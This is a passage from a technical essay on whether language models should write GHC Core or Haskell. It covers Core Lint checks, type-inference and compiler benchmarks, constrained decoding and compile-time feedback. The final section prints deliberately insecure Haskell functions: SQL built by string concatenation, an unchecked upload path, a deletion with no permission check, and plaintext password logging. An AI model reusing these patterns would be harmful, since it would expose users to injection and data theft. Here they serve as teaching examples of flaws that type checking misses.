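Diehl's version leaves out the type abstraction that would bring the type variable a into scope, so Lint would reject the definition. Diehl recommends Lint to anyone who generates Core from another language, but the example program never runs it. GHC still produces assembly, and the function works because the missing abstraction has no effect at run time. If someone who knows GHC's internals well can make this mistake in a one-line function, a recipient should expect similar mistakes from a model and always run Lint.

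The recipient, rather than the model, should write the program that calls the API, because that program is ordinary Haskell with full access to the machine and runs before Lint has checked anything. It should be a fixed reader that treats the model's output as data, builds the Core from it and runs Lint on the result. The reader should also fill in the optimiser's records, because the optimiser relies on facts in them that Lint does not fully verify. For instance, if a function is wrongly recorded as ignoring its argument, the optimiser may discard the argument.

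Such a reader would take work to maintain. Diehl's code uses names from around GHC 7.10, and GHC's developers have since renamed or reorganised many of them. One possible starting point is the format GHC uses to save definitions to disk for other modules. Seipp's proposal mentions that Peyton Jones had earlier suggested replacing External Core with this format.

### What a writer of Core must supply

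This Haskell function squares every number in a list and adds up the results:

```
sumSquares xs = sum (map (^2) xs)
```

Elaborated by hand, in the notation used so far, it becomes:

```
sumSquares : ∀a. Num a → [a] → a
sumSquares = Λa. λ(d:Num a). λ(xs:[a]).
  sum @[] $fFoldableList @a d
    (map @a @a
      (λ(x:a). (^) @a @Integer d $fIntegralInteger x 2)
      xs)
```

Without spaces, the Haskell version has 27 characters and the Core version 134, about five times as many. Haskell programmers usually give a type signature too, which brings the source to 51 characters and the ratio down to about 2.6. The difference comes from information that GHC normally works out:

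- **Type arguments.** The function needs six. For sum they are the kind of container and the type of its elements, for map the element types before and after, and for ^ the types of the base and the exponent.
- **Dictionaries.** There are four dictionary arguments. Two of them are d, the arithmetic dictionary that the caller supplies. The other two have names that GHC generates, and the writer has to know them exactly.
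- **Coercions.** This function needs none, unlike the earlier birthday function, which needed two casts.
- **Unique names.** External Core did not let an ordinary variable reuse a name that was already in scope. Inside GHC, each variable also has a unique number, which a reader program could assign.
- **Join points.** Code may jump to a join point only as its last step and must pass all the arguments at once. A writer can avoid these rules by using ordinary local functions, which GHC's optimiser turns into join points where it can.

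The type of the exponent 2 is easy to overlook because the Haskell source doesn't specify it. Several types would work, and Haskell's defaulting rule selects Integer. Core has no such rule, so the writer must choose a type and supply the matching dictionary.

Pattern matching takes even more work in Core. Diehl shows the Core for a factorial function whose Haskell source has one equation for zero and another for every other number. The Core version needs two nested case expressions. The outer one unwraps the Int to get the raw machine number, and the inner one compares that number with 0. Each case expression also records the type of its result and a name for the value it examines.

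None of this is difficult in principle, since GHC does it automatically every time it compiles a Haskell program. But each annotation is another place where the model can make a mistake that Lint will reject.

### Can models work out types?

A model that writes Core has to get the type of every expression right. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures a closely related skill with a benchmark called TF-Bench. The benchmark uses 188 functions from the Prelude, Haskell's standard library of basic functions. For each one, the model receives the function's code and the types of all the functions it calls, and has to give the function's type. About a quarter of the functions work on fixed types. The rest work on many types, and most of those need class constraints such as `Num a`.

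GHC checks each answer by compiling a small program generated for it. The program compiles only if the model's type equals the correct type up to the names of type variables.

Prelude functions are old and famous, so a model may simply remember their types. To test this, the researchers made a second version in which they replaced every meaningful name with a code such as T1 or f1. The two versions of each task have the same logical structure. The scores of some of the best models were:

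| Model | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% |
| o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.70% | 51.60% |
| o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% |

All 64 models tested did much worse without the names. A type inference algorithm would get the same score on both versions because it ignores names. The models were evidently relying on names, memory of the library, or both.

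TF-Bench only approximates the task of writing Core. A model writing its own program can use helpful names and work from the intended purpose of each part. But Core requires a correct type at every application and binding, not just one per function as in TF-Bench.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later models should do better. Reasoning before answering already made a large difference. With the names replaced, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.32% without reasoning and 51.06% with it. Extra training on code helped less reliably. It lowered one Mistral model's score on the renamed tasks from 19.68% to 11.17%, while all three models with extra training on mathematics improved.

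### Training a model on an intermediate language

A model could also learn a compiler's intermediate language from examples. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called IRIS-14B that was trained this way to translate GIMPLE into LLVM IR. These are the intermediate languages of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compiler systems for C.

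They started with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. To make training data, they compiled about 310,000 C programs from GitHub with both compilers and paired the outputs, then added some 13,000 functions from GNU software. They tested the model on two sets of unseen programs: 1,192 solutions to problems on the competitive programming site CodeForces, and 1,764 functions from real projects in a collection called ExeBench. A translation passed if it compiled and gave the right outputs.

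| Model | CodeForces: compiled | CodeForces: passed | ExeBench: compiled | ExeBench: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS-14B | 73.24% | 63.26% | 86.89% | 79.06% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.43% | 19.30% | 80.54% | 72.84% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.83% | 10.33% | 68.86% | 48.49% |
| LLM Compiler | 80.93% | 0.45% | 61.80% | 23.23% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 0.06% | 0.02% | 42.39% | 31.76% |

Training mattered far more than size on the harder set. Kimi K2 has about 70 times as many parameters as IRIS-14B but passed a sixth as many CodeForces tasks. The same training method could be used for Core, because anyone can generate as many pairs of Haskell and Core as they like by running GHC on public Haskell code.

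Judging a model by whether its output compiles can be misleading. LLM Compiler, trained on a large amount of LLVM IR, produced valid code for the CodeForces tasks more often than any other model tested, but fewer than 1 in 150 of those valid programs did what the original did. A model trained to satisfy Core Lint could fail in the same way unless its training also rewarded correct behaviour.

IRIS-14B made errors like those we should expect in elaboration. C structs, which are records with several fields, raised the failure rate by almost 35 percentage points, more than any other feature. GIMPLE leaves each field's position in memory implicit in the struct's type, while LLVM IR code has to compute it explicitly. Translations also failed to compile more often than not once the original C exceeded about 50 lines.

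LLVM IR is an easier target than Core in one respect, because it has no type abstractions, class dictionaries or coercions. More importantly, IRIS-14B does a job that no maintained tool does, whereas GHC already translates Haskell into Core. A model that first works out a Haskell program and then elaborates it into Core does the second step by guesswork, even though GHC has an algorithm for it. Training a model on Core would make sense only if the model could write better programs in Core than in Haskell.

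### A language without variable names

Core and Haskell both date from long before language models. Alasdair Allan designed the language Vera for models to write. It has no variable names because, he argues, models often make mistakes about which name refers to which value. A Vera program instead refers to a value by its type and how recently the program introduced it. The most recent integer is @Int.0, and the one before it is @Int.1.

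Every Vera function must also declare what it requires of its inputs, what it guarantees about its result and what effects it may have, such as network access. The compiler tries to prove these statements with Z3, an automatic theorem prover, and turns those it can't decide into run-time checks. Core, by contrast, has nowhere to state what a function should compute.

In *VeraBench* (2026), aallan tested six models on 50 problems. None of the models had seen Vera in training, so each learned it from a reference document in the prompt. The figures are the share of programs that gave the correct output:

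| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% |

These numbers come from Vera's designer and from one run per model. In an earlier run, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83% in Vera and 79% in TypeScript, but in the run shown here it did better in TypeScript. Vera also differs from Python in many ways besides its missing names, so we can't tell how much the missing names contributed. A fair test would compare Vera with a version of Vera that had names.

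The results still suggest that a model can write a language without having seen it many times. Kimi K2.5, the newest of the six models, solved every problem in Vera, a strict language described in its prompt. A model might learn Core's rules the same way, though the Vera problems were small and Core's rules are harder to describe.

Referring to variables by position creates its own problems. In a Vera function with two integer arguments, @Int.1 is the first argument and @Int.0 is the second, according to Neward's June 2026 catalogue entry on the language. Vera's introductory example, safe_divide, returns @Int.0 / @Int.1, so it divides its second argument by its first, the opposite of what most people would expect. The function's guarantee uses the same order as its code, so the compiler proves the function correct whether or not the order was intended.

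### How well models write Haskell

In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models write Haskell. Their evaluation, FPEval, has 721 programming tasks from the interview-practice site LeetCode (184 easy, 346 medium and 191 hard). They gave three OpenAI models each task in Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Java, with a description and a template that included the function's type. The models had one attempt at each task in each language. They turned off GPT-5's reasoning to compare it with the older models.

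The results for GPT-5 were as follows. The last column is a calculation from the others.

| Language | Did not compile | Failed tests | Timed out | Passed | Test failures among programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 24.28% | 32.63% | 0.76% | 42.34% | 43% |
| OCaml | 13.73% | 33.38% | 0.72% | 52.16% | 39% |
| Scala | 9.27% | 32.37% | 0% | 58.36% | 36% |
| Java | 4.62% | 27.48% | 6.76% | 61.14% | 29% |

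For Haskell, 100 − 24.28 = 75.72% of the programs compiled, and 32.63 / 75.72 is about 43%. So GHC accepted many programs that gave wrong answers, and their Core would normally pass Lint too. The Haskell programs that compiled were no more reliable than the Java ones, despite Haskell's stricter types. But this is little evidence about the type systems themselves, because models have been trained on much more Java.

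Compilation failures account for more than half of Haskell's disadvantage. Among the programs that compiled, 56% passed in Haskell and 64% in Java, a gap of 8 points, compared with 19 across all programs. The 8-point gap may understate Haskell's remaining disadvantage, since the programs that failed to compile were probably attempts at harder tasks. The paper doesn't separate syntax errors from type errors in Haskell's 24.28% compilation failure rate.

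Haskell's compilation failure rate hardly changed between models. It was 25.52% for GPT-3.5, 21.36% for GPT-4o and 24.28% for GPT-5, while the pass rate tripled. OCaml's compilation failure rate fell from 43.14% to 13.73%. Lang and colleagues suggest that models have too little Haskell in their training data. If so, Core should be even harder for them to write, because people rarely publish it.

Asking GPT-5 to correct its own Haskell programs raised the number of correct ones only from 287 to 301. (The starting figure is slightly lower than the pass rate in the table implies.) Adding static analysis results and a list of common mistakes gave 295 correct programs. Neither method let the model run the compiler repeatedly and respond to each error, as coding agents now do.

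The paper appeared in 2026, but its newest model is from 2025 and answered without reasoning and within 2,048 tokens. The 24% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do with reasoning and a compiler. The gain from reasoning on TF-Bench and Kimi K2.5's perfect score in Vera both suggest that newer models' code would compile far more often. These results are less informative about the 43%, because a model that makes fewer type errors may not give fewer wrong answers.

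### Weighing the two routes

Writing Core directly removes GHC's front end from the process, but this matters less than it might appear to. The recipient of a Haskell program has to run the front end but can check its output with Core Lint. Lint often catches the results of bugs in the main type checker, so the recipient depends much less on that checker being correct.

The recipient does have to trust the front end in other ways. The front end must choose the right dictionaries and defaults, because a wrong choice can produce well-typed Core that behaves differently from the source program. It must also be safe to run on hostile input. Template Haskell, for example, runs code from the source file during compilation, before there is any Core to check, so the recipient has to disable it. The recipient also needs a time limit, because a hostile author could write code that triggers the exponential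 worst case of type inference.

Haskell closes some holes that Core leaves open. The function convert, which used an incomplete case expression to turn any type into any other, can also be written in Haskell:

```
convert :: a -> b
convert x = case Right x of Left y -> y
```

GHC accepts a Haskell pattern match that omits a case, though it warns the user if asked to. When GHC translates the match into Core, it adds a branch that stops the program with an error if the missing case occurs. The same omission in code written directly in Core could make the program read memory as the wrong type. Haskell also has no syntax for declaring a false coercion axiom or inserting one of the optimiser's rubbish fillers. An author can still import unsafeCoerce or the raw memory primitives, so the recipient has to restrict imports whether the code is written in Haskell or Core.

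Writing Core directly would require extra rules to forbid each of these constructs and a reader to load the Core. The recipient would have to maintain this new code and trust part of it. It would replace a front end that many Haskell users have tested for decades.

Core has the advantage of being fully explicit, so a reader can see which type each literal has and which dictionary each call uses. A checker can also test a fragment before the rest of the program exists, which would help with checking code as the model writes it. A model can get part of this benefit in Haskell by adding type signatures and writing type arguments with @, as in Core, where inference might make an unexpected choice. GHC then checks the code against those types instead of inferring them.

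On this evidence, the model should write Haskell and the recipient should run Lint on the Core that GHC produces. Haskell fails to compile more often, but this is a weak objection because a failed compilation wastes time without letting harmful code through, and the model can usually try again.

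## Checking types while the model is still writing

GHC usually checks a model's program only after the model has finished writing it. By then, a type error in the third line may have affected everything below it. Constrained decoding tries to prevent this by blocking, at each step, any token that would leave no way to complete an acceptable program. A token is the unit a language model writes in, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

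Earlier constrained decoders mostly enforced grammar, such as matching brackets. This helps little with code, because models rarely get the grammar wrong. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) studied six open models writing TypeScript, which is JavaScript with a type system. Only 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and the other 94% were failed type checks. The paper therefore introduces a decoder that enforces types.

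### The sample-and-check loop

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Mündler and colleagues add a check after the pick:

1. The decoder picks a token and provisionally adds it to the program so far.
2. A completion engine decides whether any further text could turn the result into a well-typed program.
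3. If so, the decoder keeps the token and asks the model for the next set of probabilities.
4. If not, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the rest and picks again.

The model may stop only when the program is complete and well-typed. The decoder always finds a token it can keep, because the program so far has at least one valid completion and the vocabulary includes all common single characters.

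The loop adds little work because the first pick is nearly always acceptable, and picking again does not require another run of the model. On one set of tasks, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model tested. Older decoders check the whole vocabulary before picking a token. When Mündler and colleagues tried that with their type rules, every task exceeded a five-minute limit.

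### Judging an unfinished program

An ordinary type checker cannot serve as the completion engine because it checks whether a text is a well-typed program, and a half-written program almost never is. It would reject `return 1 +`, even though adding `2;` would make the line valid. The completion engine has to account for all the texts that could follow.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is writing a function that tests whether a string represents a whole number:

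```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` has type `number`, but `parseInt` requires a string. Here are five ways the text might continue:

| Next text | Effect |
|---|---|
| `;` | Ends the line inside an open bracket, which is a syntax error |
| `ber` | Turns `num` into `number`, a variable that does not exist |
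| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | Converts the number to a string, which is correct |

A grammar check rejects only the semicolon. Without the type constraint, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile.

Mündler and colleagues' engine is an automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves between states. Each state records the piece of syntax being read, the existing variables and their types, and the type required at the current position. The automaton can be in several states at once, because text such as `num` might be a finished name or the start of a longer one.

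The automaton is a prefix automaton because every state it can reach leads to at least one complete program. If any state is left after reading a token, the program can still be completed. If none is left, the decoder rejects the token.

Building such an automaton is harder, because it must never enter a state with no way out. After `parseInt(num`, it has a number and needs a string, so it must find out whether any operation leads from one to the other. It searches a graph in which the points are types and the arrows are operations:

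```
number  --.toString-->  () => string  --call-->  string
```

The member `toString` is a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. The search finds that calling it gives the required type, so the automaton allows `.toString`. It rejects a comma or closing bracket directly after `num`, because the argument would still be a number.

This search might never end. TypeScript values have a member called `valueOf`, a function that returns a value of the same type. Reading `valueOf` from a function gives a function that returns a function, and repeating the step gives ever larger types. Mündler and colleagues stop following a route when its types become too complex. The search never accepts a dead end, but it can miss a valid route, which causes the decoder to block a correct program.

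The decoder also covers only part of TypeScript. It has 11,249 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the TypeScript compiler.

### Results for TypeScript

The six models had between 2 and 34 billion parameters. Mündler and colleagues tested them on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming tasks. Each model made four attempts at each of 159 HumanEval tasks and one at each of 384 MBPP tasks. The HumanEval results for writing a function from a description were:

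| Model | Did not compile, of 636 | With type constraint | Correct | With type constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

The paper's headline figures for this kind of task are 74.8% fewer compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% fewer on MBPP. Averaging its results for the individual models gives 75.3% and 52.1%. The number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, and the median time per task rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

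The gain in correct programs is small partly because there was little room for improvement. Only 17 of Qwen2.5 32B's 636 HumanEval attempts failed to compile, so a perfect type constraint could have added at most 2.7 percentage points to its pass rate. Programs that compile can also be wrong. Over both benchmarks, the constraint made 21 of Qwen's failed programs compile, and 15 of those were correct. For Gemma 2 2B, it made 99 compile, but the pass rates imply that only about 15 were correct.

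The experiment's design also favoured the constraint. Because the decoder does not cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first let each model write freely and ran the real compiler on the result. They regenerated only the programs that failed to compile, this time with the constraint. The constraint therefore could not break a program that already compiled, and each failed program got a second attempt, which the unconstrained version did not allow.

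Their repair experiment is a fairer comparison, because the model gets the failed program and the compiler's error message with or without the constraint. Qwen2.5 32B was given 292 failed HumanEval programs to repair. With the error message alone, all but 36 then compiled (88%), and with the constraint added, all but 13 did (96%).

Some errors remained because the decoder guarantees a well-typed program only if the model finishes one. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `sort` on a number, which has no such member. The decoder steered it to `toString`, and the model kept adding string operations until it reached the limit. Mündler and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to this kind of endless repetition.

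### When the constraint blocks valid programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues ran the same decoder on the same six models but applied it to every program. They repeated each test ten times at three levels of randomness. The unconstrained models produced significantly more correct programs in all but two comparisons, and in those two the difference was not significant.

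At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six models, solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Even the share of its programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some runs hit the time or length limit and others crashed the decoder.

The main cause was that the decoder does not support some valid TypeScript. Its type checker rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. In one task, the model must count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Its natural solution calls a function `isPalindrome` and defines it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the decoder accepts only names that the program has already defined. Once the model has written `is`, the decoder pushes it towards the built-in function `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number". The model then defines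 a helper function that nothing calls, and the program type-checks but gives the wrong answer.

Biagiola and colleagues also trained the models to produce output the decoder accepts. After this training, Qwen2.5 32B solved 77.6% of HumanEval tasks with the constraint and 82.0% without it. Gemma 2 2B scored almost the same either way, mainly because its unconstrained score had fallen.

To separate the idea of constrained decoding from the gaps in this decoder, they ran a further test with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. TOML's grammar is small enough for a decoder to cover completely. They then made stricter versions that banned one feature at a time, without reducing what a file could express. The figures are the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer:

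| Model | No constraint | Full grammar | No space before `=` | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% | 62.5% |

The full grammar helped the small model a lot but didn't help the newest model. Banning an optional space, which has no effect on a file's meaning, cut the newest model's score to almost zero. Banning comments did no harm. A restriction seems to do harm when it forbids something the model writes all the time, even something trivial.

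Core's rule that the default alternative comes first could have the same effect, because in Haskell the catch-all pattern comes last. A decoder that enforced Core's order would push a model away from the order used in almost all its Haskell training data. It would be safer to let the model write the alternatives in either order and have the program that reads the Core rearrange them.

### Type inhabitation in System F

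System F raises a problem that the TypeScript decoder mostly avoids, which is deciding whether any term has a particular type, given the variables in scope. This problem is called type inhabitation, and a type is inhabited if such a term exists. In System F, ∀α. α → α is inhabited by the identity function, but ∀α. ∀β. α → β is not inhabited, because a function that must work for every α and β cannot turn a value of type α into one of type β.

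A completion engine that never made mistakes would have to solve this problem. Suppose a model has written only the beginning of a definition:

```
f : T =
```

A valid program can follow if and only if T is inhabited. Martin Löb proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide this for every type in System F. His proof was about logic, but it applies because System F's types can be read as logical formulas and its terms as proofs of them, so a type has a term exactly when the corresponding formula has a proof. In 2019, Andrej Dudenhefner and Jakob Rehof published a simpler argument. They showed that an algorithm for inhabitation could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, a problem already known to be undecidable.

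The basic language behind the TypeScript decoder does not have this difficulty, because the decoder can always fill a gap with a literal such as `0` or `""`, or with a function that returns one. The decoder only has to work out whether an expression the model has already started can be extended to have the required type.

Core escapes for a different reason. It allows recursive definitions, so the following expression has type T for any ordinary type T:

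```
let loop:T = loop in loop
```

To check the definition, Lint assumes that `loop` has type T and confirms that the body, also `loop`, has type T. The expression is well-typed, although it never produces a value when it runs. Any gap in a Core program that needs an ordinary value can therefore be filled with at least this expression, so the undecidability of inhabitation in System F does not prevent a decoder for Core from working.

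The decoder only has to look for contradictions in what the model has already written, and Core's explicit types make these easier to find than in Haskell. Take the earlier example of an ill-typed function, which applied `not` to a list of words. Suppose the model has written:

```
not (words s
```

In Haskell, this text can still become well typed. The model might continue with `== [])`, which compares the list with the empty list and so gives `not` a `Bool`. In Core, a function always comes before its arguments, so a comparison would have had to start before `words`. Only a cast after `words s` could now make it a `Bool`, and there is no coercion from a list of strings to `Bool`. A decoder for Core could therefore reject the text at this point.

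A loop can fill any gap except a missing coercion, because Core's rules for building coercions do not include recursion. A looping coercion would be unsafe, since casts are erased and the program would go ahead with the false conversion without ever running the loop. Once the model has started a cast between two specific types, the decoder has to determine whether a real coercion exists between them. Type families can make that undecidable again, because without GHC's usual restrictions they can express any computation.

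Recursion also makes the constraint less informative. If a user asks for a function of type ∀a. ∀b. a → b, an exact decoder for pure System F would allow no first token, which would show that the request is impossible. A decoder for Core would let the model finish with a loop, a call to an error function or the incomplete case expression in `convert`. In general, a decoder can force a model to write a useless program when no other well-typed completion is left.

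Core would have the `isPalindrome` problem too, since its top-level definitions can refer to each other in any order. A delivery format could avoid this by making the model list the names and types of all its top-level functions before writing any of them, so that the decoder has every function's type from the start.

### Generating the typing derivation

A constraint that blocks bad tokens does not improve the model's choice among the good ones. *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java function that should return the first odd number in a list. The model, CodeT5, gave the correct expression a low probability, possibly because it had not learned that Java automatically converts an Integer object to a plain int. With a type constraint, it wrote a different program that was well-typed but still wrong.

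In TyFlow, the model does not write program text. It chooses typing rules, and the program emerges from its choices. The system starts with the goal of finding some program p of some type t. Each rule fills in part of the program and creates smaller goals. This is how the model would produce `(λx:Bool. x) true`:

```
Goal                      Rule chosen     Program so far
p : t                     application     p₁ p₂
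p₁ : t₁ → t₂              abstraction     (λx:t₁. p₃) p₂
p₃ : t₂, where x : t₁     variable        (λx:Bool. x) p₂
p₂ : Bool                 constant        (λx:Bool. x) true
```

When the model chooses the variable rule, it must also name the variable and give its type. The system then resolves t₁ to Bool and updates the remaining goal. At every step the model receives the current goal, with the type it has to produce and the variables it may use, so it does not have to work these out from the earlier text.

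Huang and colleagues report that TyFlow eliminated ill-typed programs, under the type rules they implemented, and substantially increased the number of programs that passed all their tests. However, a model has to be trained to write in this form. Existing programs can supply the training data, since a type checker can produce the derivation for each one.

Core is already close to this representation, since an expression's form determines its typing rule and the type arguments record most of the other decisions. TyFlow would add the current goal at every step. A tool could supply that goal so that a model writing Core doesn't have to work it out. Tests by He and colleagues suggest that models are poor at working out types when names give them no hints.

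### Constraints that users can program

The TypeScript decoder has its type rules built in, so supporting another language or property means rewriting much of it. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the general machinery from the rules. The user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule.

Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop handles the next token as follows:

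1. It works out the ways to read the text so far. The 2 may be a complete number or the first digit of a longer one.
2. It builds a description of every program that could begin this way. There are infinitely many, but the description is finite because it can refer back to itself.
3. It applies the pruners. One removes programs that contain an even number, and the other removes programs with an odd total.
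4. It checks whether any program is left.

The decoder blocks `+` because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another `2` because the model could still write `1+221`.

Step 4 is undecidable in general, even for rules that are easy to check on a complete program, so pruners may have to approximate. Nagy and colleagues wrote pruners for the types of a subset of TypeScript and for equivalence to a reference program. Models met each requirement more often with its pruner than with unconstrained decoding or a grammar alone.

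Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *AGDECODE* that a pruner that tracked the values of variables would need to describe far too many cases. Their system translates the rules and the unfinished program into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. They used it to stop models from writing C code that divides by zero, follows a null pointer or reads a variable before setting it. For example, the decoder allows `16 / num` only where the program has established that `num` is not zero. When the solver cannot decide, the decoder can reject the token or let the model continue and check again later.

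Value-based rules of this kind would be useful for Core, whose types do not prevent a program from writing past the end of an array. But each added rule could also block a valid program, with the drawbacks that Biagiola and colleagues measured.

### Sending compiler errors during generation

A constrained decoder cannot show the model why it blocked a token, and the model cannot change what it has already written. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the TypeScript decoder, describes a system that avoids both problems. It checks unfinished Rust programs with the ordinary Rust compiler. When it finds an error, it stops the model and restarts it with the partial program and the error message in the prompt.

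To make this possible, a tool they call a sealor turns the unfinished program into a complete one. In their example, the model is writing a function that processes a message:

```
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
let prio = tag.
```

The variable `tag` is a view of the message's header, not a copy. The middle line deletes the header from the message, and the last line then tries to use `tag`. Rust forbids changing a value while a view of it is still in use. The sealor keeps the finished lines, simplifies the unfinished one and adds a placeholder:

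```
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
&tag;
hole_val()
```

The placeholder `hole_val()` has whatever type its position requires. Its body stops the program, and code that never returns can have any type, which is also why the looping expression in Core works. Stopping the program does no harm here because nobody runs the sealed version.

The compiler reports the conflict over `tag`, and the model can fix it by changing the top line so that `tag` is a copy. A constrained decoder would have blocked the dot after `tag`, so the model would have had to continue with a longer name starting with `tag`.

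A constrained decoder must block every dead end because the model cannot backtrack, so it errs on the side of blocking valid programs. The sealor is instead designed never to cause the rejection of a program that the model could still complete. It may miss an error at first, which is acceptable because a later check or the final compilation will catch it. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this property in Lean, a proof assistant, for a small model of Rust, but give only informal arguments for the full language. The system also ignores undefined names until the end of the file, so it does not reject a call to an undefined function like `isPalindrome` before then.

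The tests had seven models translate C libraries into Rust and write small programs with recently changed library functions. Each cell in the table gives the result with ordinary feedback, where the model sees compiler errors only after finishing, followed by the result with feedback during generation.

| Model | C to Rust: did not compile | C to Rust: correct | New functions: did not compile | New functions: correct |
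|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.5% | 50.4% → 52.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% | 78.3% → 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1% → 15.4% | 51.3% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 16.7% | 53.3% → 71.7% |
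| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2% → 12.7% | 54.8% → 53.1% | 21.7% → 15.0% | 68.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

On average, 65.9% of programs did not compile when the models had no feedback. Ordinary feedback cut this to 20.7%, and feedback during generation cut it to 13.1%. The early messages are also easier to use. Half of them arrived within three lines of the error, compared with 89 lines for ordinary feedback, and they listed 5.5 separate errors on average instead of 13.8. Feedback during generation also added less time per task, an average of 135 seconds instead of 233, because the models spent less time completing programs that could not compile.

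### Which models can use these methods, and which still need them

The TypeScript decoder, ChopChop and AGDecode all need the model's token probabilities and control over which token it produces next. Anyone running an open model has both. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the chosen tokens, so they would have to build the constraint into their own systems, as some already do for JSON. TyFlow needs even more access because it has to train the model. Generative Compilation needs only the text as the model produces it, so it could test Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

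Strong models still make type errors when the task or the language is hard. Without feedback, Opus 4.8's code failed to compile about 52% of the time on both Rust tasks. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation of 2024 and 2025 models in which the failure rate for OCaml and Haskell was 40% to 60%. FPEval found a much lower rate, 24%, for GPT-5 in Haskell.

But these models are also good at fixing their errors after seeing compiler messages, as coding agents routinely do, so checking earlier helps less. For Opus 4.8, feedback during generation almost eliminated compilation failures but raised the share of correct programs by less than two percentage points on either task. Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.2 gained 14 and 18 points on one task each. Newer models have since come out, and they probably gain less on the same tasks.

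For a model that writes Haskell, Generative Compilation looks like the most promising of these methods. GHC could do the checking, and `undefined` is a suitable placeholder because it has every ordinary type. Someone would have to write a sealor for Haskell; the one for Rust took about 5,000 lines.

These methods help the model meet the format, but the recipient would still need to run GHC and Core Lint to decide whether to accept the code. The methods run alongside the model, so a recipient who only receives the finished code cannot tell whether the author used them, and a hostile author would leave them out.

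Checking types during generation also does little about programs that compile but are wrong. In the C-to-Rust task with feedback during generation, 97.4% of Opus 4.8's programs compiled, but 36% of those failed their tests.

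## Programs that type-check and are still wrong or insecure

A program can compile and still fail its tests, or pass its tests and still be open to attack. GHC accepts all six functions below, none of which uses an escape hatch, and the Core it produces from them passes Lint.

### Six well-typed functions

The first four have IO in their types because they act on the outside world. The operator ++ joins two strings, and runQuery, removePost and checkPassword stand for ordinary library functions.

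```
findUser :: Connection -> String -> IO [Row]
findUser db name =
  runQuery db ("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" ++ name ++ "'")

readUpload :: String -> IO String
readUpload name = readFile ("uploads/" ++ name)

deletePost :: User -> PostId -> IO ()
deletePost user post = removePost post

login :: String -> String -> IO Bool
login name password = do
  appendFile "login.log" (name ++ " " ++ password ++ "\n")
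  checkPassword name password
```

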